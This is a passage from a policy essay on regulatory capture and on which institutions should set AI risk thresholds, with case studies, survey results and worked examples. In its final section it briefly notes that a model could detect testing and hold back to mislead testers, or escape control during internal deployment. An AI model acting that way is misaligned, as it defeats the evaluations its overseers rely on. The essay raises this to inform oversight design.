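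Hundreds of companies and trade groups joined a coalition against those limits, and industry and its allies in Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to publish the data because it had promised the participants confidentiality. The demand itself had some merit, because six cities differ in many ways besides their air, and a limit that costs billions of dollars deserves a careful check.

Harvard instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that EPA and vehicle manufacturers fund jointly. The institute chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski, which audited the records and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 the team reported a difference in death rates of 28%, almost the same as the original figure. It also found that the risk was greater for people with less education. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths too, so soot might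 not explain the whole effect.

The campaign continued after the reanalysis. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2002 that EPA could rely on published studies without obtaining their data. Between 2014 and 2017, House Republicans passed three bills against what they called "secret science", but none passed the Senate. EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt proposed a similar rule in 2018, and his successor, Andrew Wheeler, issued it in January 2021. The rule required the agency to give more weight to studies whose underlying data outsiders could reanalyse.

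Krewski's team had already checked the Harvard data without publishing anybody's medical history. That weakens the case supporters could make for the rule, that scientists ought to be able to check each other's work. The rule would have let EPA discount studies like the Harvard one because of how researchers stored the data, even if nobody had found a mistake.

The rule lasted less than a month. Environmental groups sued in Montana, and on 27 January Judge Brian Morris found that EPA had wrongly treated the rule as a matter of internal procedure. The agency had claimed authority only for procedural rules, so his decision left the rule with very little legal basis. The new Biden administration asked him to cancel it, and he did on 1 February. He did not rule on whether the policy itself was reasonable.

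The idea has partly returned. Tran and colleagues note that President Trump's 2025 order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" directs agencies to use reproducible and transparent science. Officials could use that wording to demand better evidence or to disregard confidential health studies.

The Six Cities campaign is easier to describe as attempted capture than as successful capture. Companies and politicians pressed for the data for two decades, even after an independent check that carmakers had helped pay for. But EPA kept using the studies and later tightened the limit twice.

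### Supplying the evidence on AI

The positions are reversed in AI, because developers hold most of the undisclosed data. A "secret science" rule for AI would exclude much of the companies' own safety evidence, including most of what METR found informative at Anthropic. The Health Effects Institute is a better model. A similar body for AI could take money from both government and developers, choose its own reviewers and examine confidential data on the public's behalf.

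At present, outside evaluators' access to a model depends largely on its developer. Martino Lena recalls that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a regulator that depends on such decisions can't plan its own evidence gathering.

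Tran's group found little support for one theory of regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, in 2,664 substantial public comments about 40 potential federal AI rules and requests for information. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

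Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of those organisations were civil society groups. But when businesses cited their own research articles, 64% of the articles were preprints that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

These findings are reassuring about public comments but don't resolve the larger worry about company influence. A count of citations doesn't measure whether officials believed what was cited, and companies can make their best arguments in private meetings. A company that wants to keep a threshold vague may also gain more by withholding evidence than by supplying it. Experts in nine of Wei's interviews described companies withholding information in this way or releasing only favourable examples.

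### Who should pay the auditor?

Auditors could correct for some of this by checking what companies report. The White House accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that those auditors have no deadline. Illinois's law will require audits to be independent, but even an auditor with no shares in a developer has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. An auditor who reports bad news may lose that client and discourage other developers from hiring it.

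An experiment in India produced unusually direct evidence of how much this matters. In 1996, the state of Gujarat introduced environmental audits in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The reports were unreliable, and in 2009 the state's pollution regulator sought researchers' help in redesigning the system, according to UChicago Urban Labs. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the resulting two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

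The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. As 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, explains, 233 of them entered the new system and the rest kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit
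- independent agencies went back to some plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles, while the repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to report them as compliant.

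The experiment made all four changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement. The table shows what all four would require for AI.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator assigns auditors from an approved list | Few organisations have the necessary skills |
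| Fixed fee from a central fund | A levy on developers pays for the audits | Testing costs vary and are hard to set in advance |
| Repeat measurements | A second team reruns some of the tests | The team needs secure access to the same model |
| Bonus for accuracy | Better pay for auditors whose results hold up | Many safety judgements have no agreed right answer |

The last difficulty is the most serious, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are "adequate", whereas a second visit to a chimney can show that the first auditor was wrong. But much of an AI audit concerns facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, ran them on the version it released and fixed the security holes it knew about. The Gujarat system could work for those facts now, but it could work for the threshold itself only if the threshold were specific enough for two auditors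 to reach the same result.

Accounting offers a weaker remedy. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, in 2002 Congress let listed companies keep paying their own auditors but had independent board members choose them. It also created a public board, funded by a levy, to inspect the auditors' work. Under the accord, each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, but no public inspector checks the auditors.

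### Hiring officials and experts

Few people understand frontier AI, so the same people tend to write the rules, advise on them and work for the companies. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on California's law, discloses such moves in its author notes. Of its 13 authors and five advisers, one had since gone to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Two had joined Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI safety, and another had joined the California agency that receives companies' incident reports. The author now at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the expert report that shaped the law.

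The notes don't suggest that anyone slanted the advice to please a future employer, and the two developers gained people who understand the law they must follow. But an expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid making enemies there, and may not notice the effect. A former congressional staffer could also use old contacts to get a hearing. One of Wei's interviewees predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

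Cédric O, a former French digital minister, is the clearest case because his move is linked to a specific rule. He became an adviser and shareholder at the French developer Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Birhane's group found ten prominent moves or overlapping roles of this kind in its 100 articles, six of them in the United States. In four cases, the official still held a stake in a company while in office.

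A long ban on changing jobs would keep many of the best people out of government. It seems better to have officials and advisers disclose when job talks began, withdraw from decisions about the company from that date, and wait a year or so before lobbying former colleagues. Author notes like Carnegie's give the new employer but not the date of the first job talk, which would be more informative.

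### Election spending

AI money entered American elections on a large scale in 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One report gives a total of $79 million across 68 races for Congress (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A different tracker recorded $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of AI (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*).

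Leading the Future, the network that favours light regulation, wants a single national law to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) listed Anthropic in February as the only disclosed donor to the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections. That restriction has limited effect if the gift frees other money for campaigns.

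The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, after a public backlash against data centres, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans either network supported then lost, in a year when Democrats did well everywhere.

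The money therefore had little visible effect. However, the threat of election spending could still influence thresholds if it deters other legislators from proposing strict ones, and this effect wouldn't appear in a count of bills. The RAISE Act shows how hard industry influence is to establish. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final version. The industry liked the result, but Hochul might have had her own reasons for wanting New York's rules to resemble California's.

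Anthropic's support for stricter rules deserves the same suspicion as its competitors' opposition. A former congressional staffer told Wei's group that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic may also believe what it says about the danger. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity by campaigning for a threshold that its own next model would fail.

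### Governments, threatened professions and funders

Companies that don't develop AI also have an interest in where a threshold lies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from industries that AI threatens, including education, health care, finance, law and the media. These industries would benefit from thresholds that are too strict, and could present their commercial worries as safety concerns. This is harder when a threshold covers a narrow capability, such as helping people build pathogens, because a lawyer who fears losing work can't easily argue that a model has it.

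Governments also have conflicts of interest. A defence ministry that wants to use the most capable model has a reason to judge it safe enough, and the AI Act does not address this conflict because it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Ties between governments and AI companies are also getting closer. In November, Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, the former US Army Secretary, two months after he resigned. Governments also protect their own companies. The US government's letter against the EU Code served American developers, and Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Officials can serve such interests without ever meeting a lobbyist, so rules that cover only lobbying would not prevent this.

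Philanthropic funders usually have no profit at stake, but they have strong views about how dangerous AI is. If one foundation pays for the research behind a threshold, the groups that campaign for it, and the training of the experts who review it, those experts will look more independent of each other than they are. Disclosure rules should cover grants from foundations as well as payments from developers. Many funders already ask companies for disclosure, so few would object publicly.

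## Which body should set thresholds for AI?

Every candidate for setting thresholds has conflicts of interest, and a body suited to one part of the job may be unsuited to the others. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone who decides how much risk is acceptable has to settle three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to act when all of these are uncertain. Whoever settles them does so on behalf of everyone who might be hurt. Turning the accepted risk into a capability threshold, and testing whether a model has crossed it, requires technical knowledge instead.

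The table rates eight candidates. Legitimacy means the right to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The ratings are rough judgements, and a well-written law could improve several of them.

| Body | Legitimacy | Expertise | Access to evidence | Speed | Resistance to capture | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak | Strong | Strong | Fast | Weak | Its own models, worldwide |
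| Industry body | Weak | Strong | What members share | Medium | Weak | Its members |
| Legislature | Strong | Weak | Weak | Slow | Mixed | One country or state |
| Executive agency | Fair | Fair | Strong if the law grants it | Medium | Mixed | One country |
| Independent commission | Fair | Fair | Strong if the law grants it | Medium | Fair | One country |
| Licensed private verifiers | Weak | Strong | Strong if the law grants it | Fast | Weak if developers choose them | Wherever governments accept them |
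| Citizens' assembly | Fair | Weak | What organisers provide | Slow | Strong | Usually one country |
| International body | Mixed | Fair | Weak without inspections | Slow | Mixed | Widest |

### What experts prefer

Schuett and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds, in a survey published by an Oxford research initiative. In autumn 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of the 379 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them rated each of these five:

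| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

No statement in the survey was rated lower than leaving thresholds to companies alone. The support for panels is harder to interpret because that option excluded nobody, which made it easy to agree with, and did not specify who decides when a panel is divided. The survey also treated "governments" as one option, although a legislature and an agency have very different strengths.

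The experts were less enthusiastic about consulting the public (0.66) than about consulting academics (1.43) or AI companies (1.12). Some worried that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public how much a model helps an attacker, but a poor reason to exclude them from deciding how much help is acceptable. Nearly half of the experts who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, and the researchers call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

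### Developers and their industry body

Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would let them write their own. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow frameworks covering "risk thresholds" for catastrophic risk. The law would need to define that term carefully. Schuett's group notes that some organisations use "risk threshold" interchangeably with "capability threshold", so a company might comply without stating how much risk it accepts.

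In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous AI capabilities pose "risks to all of us" and that companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. They point out that food and drug makers lost that right long ago. Developers could reply that outsiders still know too little about AI to make this decision. But drug regulators make the final decision on drugs even though they depend on the manufacturer's own trials.

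An industry body could at least stop companies from using their rivals' conduct as an excuse to accept more risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) accepts that a baseline that moves with the market may allow "risk creep", but warns that a fixed one could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. The Forum suggests that common practices across the industry might help. It could also propose a fixed baseline for all its members.

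Newman and colleagues don't consider such groups independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their money. The Forum doesn't ask for the final say, and writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". This statement from the industry's own association makes it hard to argue that the choice is purely technical. The Forum also has no power over developers that don't join, and rivals that agree to delay products may breach competition law.

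### Legislators and agencies

The argument that elected legislators should choose the accepted risk goes back to a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene in workplaces. Justice William Rehnquist argued that Congress had unlawfully left the agency to decide how much safety was worth paying for. He wrote that elected representatives must make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks". The Court has never adopted his view as a general rule, and it ruled the other way in *Whitman*. His view is still sound advice for legislators, because voters can see who chose the number when Congress writes it into law itself.

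Congress has occasionally written numerical risk thresholds into law. Its 1990 rewrite of the rules on toxic air pollutants requires further standards for some industries if the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is 1 in a million or more.

Thresholds set in statute are hard to change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists then learned to detect smaller traces, but Congress didn't replace the ban for pesticide residues until 1996. A capability threshold in a statute would go out of date much sooner, though an accepted level of risk could last longer.

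Several American proposals of 2026 concentrate on powers instead of numbers:

- A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
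- Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.
- A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards.

If the law gives the government power to block a model but doesn't set a risk threshold, each administration can decide for itself how much risk is too much, and can decide differently for a company it likes.

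The most detailed plan for an agency is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper of November 2026. It proposes that the federal standards institute (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have to publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as bank examiners do at large banks, with full access to models and facilities.

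This plan handles access and expertise well. Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that no developer does, and the national laboratories already employ weapons scientists. But the paper models its scale on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, which rank dangers and match precautions to them. Such a scale doesn't set how much risk may remain once the precautions are in place. Officials would still have to decide that, and the agencies might never write the decision down.

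Regulators may have the best claim to define acceptable risk, as Koessler et al. argue, but an agency answers to a president, who may prefer to keep its standards private. In September, CBS News reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A statute can fix this by making a threshold unenforceable until the agency has published it with reasons.

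Staffing is a harder problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, and let it pay key experts more than ordinary civil servants.

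### Commissions and private verifiers

An independent commission can have the same powers as an agency but is less subject to the president's control. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent oversight body should license advanced AI. The closest American model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members serve staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party.

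That commission has also done what no AI regulator has yet tried. After consulting the public, it stated in 1986 how much risk a nuclear plant may add for the people living nearby. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so:

accepted yearly risk = 5/10,000 × 0.1%

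= 5 in 10 million

The 0.1% figure is still a value judgement, but anyone can understand it and compare it with familiar dangers. A similar goal for AI would need a separate limit on large disasters, because an attack that killed thousands of people would barely change an average person's risk.

A commission's independence is less secure than it looks, as President Trump showed by dismissing a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Defenders can answer that staggered terms and recorded votes still make interfering with a commission slower and more visible than replacing a single agency head.

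Private verifiers could work faster than either kind of regulator and pay better salaries. Miles Brundage (2026), a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors argue that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to verify developers' safety claims. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a draft bill, would have CAISI license independent organisations to check them. These verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate for achieving "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. If neither Congress nor CAISI defines "acceptable", private firms will choose how much risk the public bears.

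Lorica compares such firms to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking payment from the banks that issued them. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail against independent standards. That model suits checking whether an AI model has crossed a threshold much better than choosing the threshold. The surveyed experts also favoured accredited third parties for this checking (1.28), ahead of governments (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

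### What risk would the public accept?

If the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, officials could ask the public what it should be. Opinion polls provide only part of the answer. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these, 58% chose "not far enough", as did 56% of AI experts in a parallel survey. In autumn 2025, 2,000 American adults were polled for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In that poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted development as fast as possible.

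These answers suggest support for stricter rules but can't supply a threshold. "Proven safe" implies zero or near-zero risk, and people might answer differently if told what they would give up. Schuett's group also ran an online consultation open to anyone, which drew 45 participants, but none of its six questions asked how much risk people would accept.

The wording of a survey would greatly affect people's answers. In the opening example, a release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, or about 3 in 10 billion to each American's risk of death, as calculated earlier. Both figures describe the same release, but the second sounds far safer. A fair survey would give people both, along with the expected benefits and the downsides of delay.

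Researchers have also tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. An AI-assisted attack would be an imposed risk. But people may live with a danger because they have no alternative or don't know about it. When the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly in 1978, respondents considered most of the existing risks in the study too high. The AI experts were evenly split on using such behaviour to set thresholds (−0.02).

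A citizens' assembly could examine the question in more depth than a poll. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for giving randomly selected citizens a central role in lawmaking. In Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, 99 such citizens heard expert evidence on abortion over several weekends and recommended changing the constitution. Voters then approved the change in a referendum. An assembly on AI could hear from developers, biologists and victims of past attacks, then recommend how much risk to accept each year.

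Members of Congress aren't noticeably better than ordinary people at judging such small probabilities, and an assembly has more time to learn. This weakens the usual objection that ordinary people can't make these judgments. A more serious problem is that whoever picks the assembly's experts and writes its briefing can steer the result. The assembly's members are also unelected, so their recommendation should go to the legislature instead of taking effect by itself.

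### An international body

A pathogen released in one country can kill people in every other, so national legislators accept risks on behalf of foreigners who can't vote for them. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

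Scientists from rival countries can therefore agree on which abilities are dangerous, but the word "substantially" does not set a threshold. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors examine technology they regard as a military advantage. They could begin by having national regulators use the same tests and recognise each other's results, which would let regulators compare models without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

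### The case against binding public thresholds

Some critics would rather have no binding threshold yet. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. He asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, and whether it would cover using a coding agent to improve a training system. His question shows how easily lawmakers can regulate something they haven't defined. This is less of a problem for a biological weapons threshold, because a test can specify the tasks. Koessler's group argues that a stated risk threshold may help avoid locking in premature safety measures, because developers can meet it in whatever way works best.

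Lost benefits are a more serious concern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, but would also add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people.

lives lost through a six-month delay = 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

expected deaths avoided by the delay = 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 50

If the risk estimate is right, the delay causes ten times as many deaths as it prevents. It would prevent at least as many as it causes only if the true risk were at least ten times the estimate, and current methods can't rule out an error of that size. Most safeguards also do much less harm than a full delay. If filters block a narrow range of requests and vetted researchers get access immediately, most of the 500 people could still benefit.

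Some argue that if one country holds back on AI, others will take the lead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the White House has warned that heavy regulation could undermine competitiveness with China. This is a good argument against long unilateral bans. It is weaker against requiring safeguards before release, because they needn't slow a country's research or its own use of a model. It is weaker still against requiring protection from theft, because that also helps a country keep its lead.

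Businesses also object to facing several thresholds at once. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants a single federal law to override state laws, and calls a patchwork of them "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". ARI's coalition wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. One national capability threshold would be simpler for developers and testers, but it seems unreasonable to cancel state laws before a federal threshold exists.

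OpenAI now supports some public control. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release, and to tighten the rules as capabilities grow. This doesn't commit OpenAI to accepting limits set by a public body, but it weakens the claim that outside testing would cripple the industry.

### Dividing the job

Because no body is strong on every criterion, a better arrangement would divide the work. The legislature would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly. Experts would propose a range of capability thresholds consistent with that level of risk, and an agency or commission would choose a threshold from the range and publish its reasons. Independent testers would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and courts would review the agency or commission's decision.

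Here is how that might work for an imagined model that could help people make a biological weapon. All the numbers are invented, and several come from earlier examples.

The legislature decides that all models released after a fixed date may together add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It tells the agency to count the lives a model is likely to save but not the developer's lost revenue.

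The expert panel estimates that an attempt without AI succeeds 1 time in 100,000. Its members can't agree on how many attempts to expect, so they calculate results for three estimates. The last column shows the score on a test of relevant laboratory problem-solving at which they think a model would use up the whole allowance.

| Attempts per year | Allowed increase per attempt | Success may rise by a factor of | Test score out of 100 |
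|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 in a million | 1.5 | 70 |
| 50 | 2 in a million | 1.2 | 60 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.1 | 55 |

The agency plans for 50 attempts and explains why it did not choose 20 or 100. That makes a score of 60 dangerous. As in the earlier buffer calculation, it then subtracts 5 points for ability that testers miss and 6.6 for random error. A model that scores above 48 must not be released to the general public without strong safeguards. The earlier buffer was larger because it also allowed for improvement between tests, which doesn't apply to a finished model.

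The developer tests its new model and reports a score of 45. Independent testers, with more time and better tools, get 53. Their result counts, so the developer must add safeguards, which the testers then try to break. In the meantime, the developer may offer the model to vetted laboratories. If the safeguards hold, it can release the model to everyone.

If the developer sued, it might argue that the agency should have planned for 20 attempts, which would put the release limit at 58 and allow the model to pass. A safety group might argue for 100 attempts and a limit of 43, which even the developer's own score would exceed. The judges would ask only whether the agency had evidence for 50 and answered both objections. Everyone could see that the parties disagreed about how many people will attempt an attack, not about how much risk to accept.

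### Where it could fail

The legislature might refuse to name a number, since no politician wants to be on record as accepting a chance of mass death. It would probably write "unreasonable risk" instead, and the agency would have to choose the number itself, as an EPA Administrator does when setting an ozone limit. An assembly's recommendation might give legislators some political cover for naming one.

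The panel could also be badly wrong. If 500 people a year attempted an attack instead of 50, a model that added 2 in a million to each attempt would raise the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000, ten times what the legislature accepted. Nobody would have broken a rule, and years could pass before anyone noticed. There is even less evidence linking test scores to real attacks, because the research needed for the table's last column barely exists. At first the agency would have to choose the score largely by judgement, and it should say so in its published reasons.

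Pressure would probably concentrate on the agency. After a few meetings with developers, officials could plan for 20 attempts and justify that number with secret intelligence that the public can't check. Panel members with security clearance would need to see the intelligence and state publicly whether it supports the choice. If the agency were too lenient, perhaps nobody would have the right to sue.

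A model could detect that it is being tested and hold back, misleading the testers. A threshold that applies only at release also comes too late for some dangers, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months, during which someone could steal it or it could escape control. ARI's coalition asks for examination before internal deployment too, so the developer would need to test and secure the model before its staff began using it widely.

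A foreign company might publish the weights of an equally capable model the following month. That release alone could use up the 1 in 10,000 risk limit, and a strict cap would then block every similar domestic model with little benefit. The legislature should decide in advance whether the agency may grant a waiver in that case. The foreign model should still count towards the running total, so that voters can see how far the risk has risen above what their representatives accepted.
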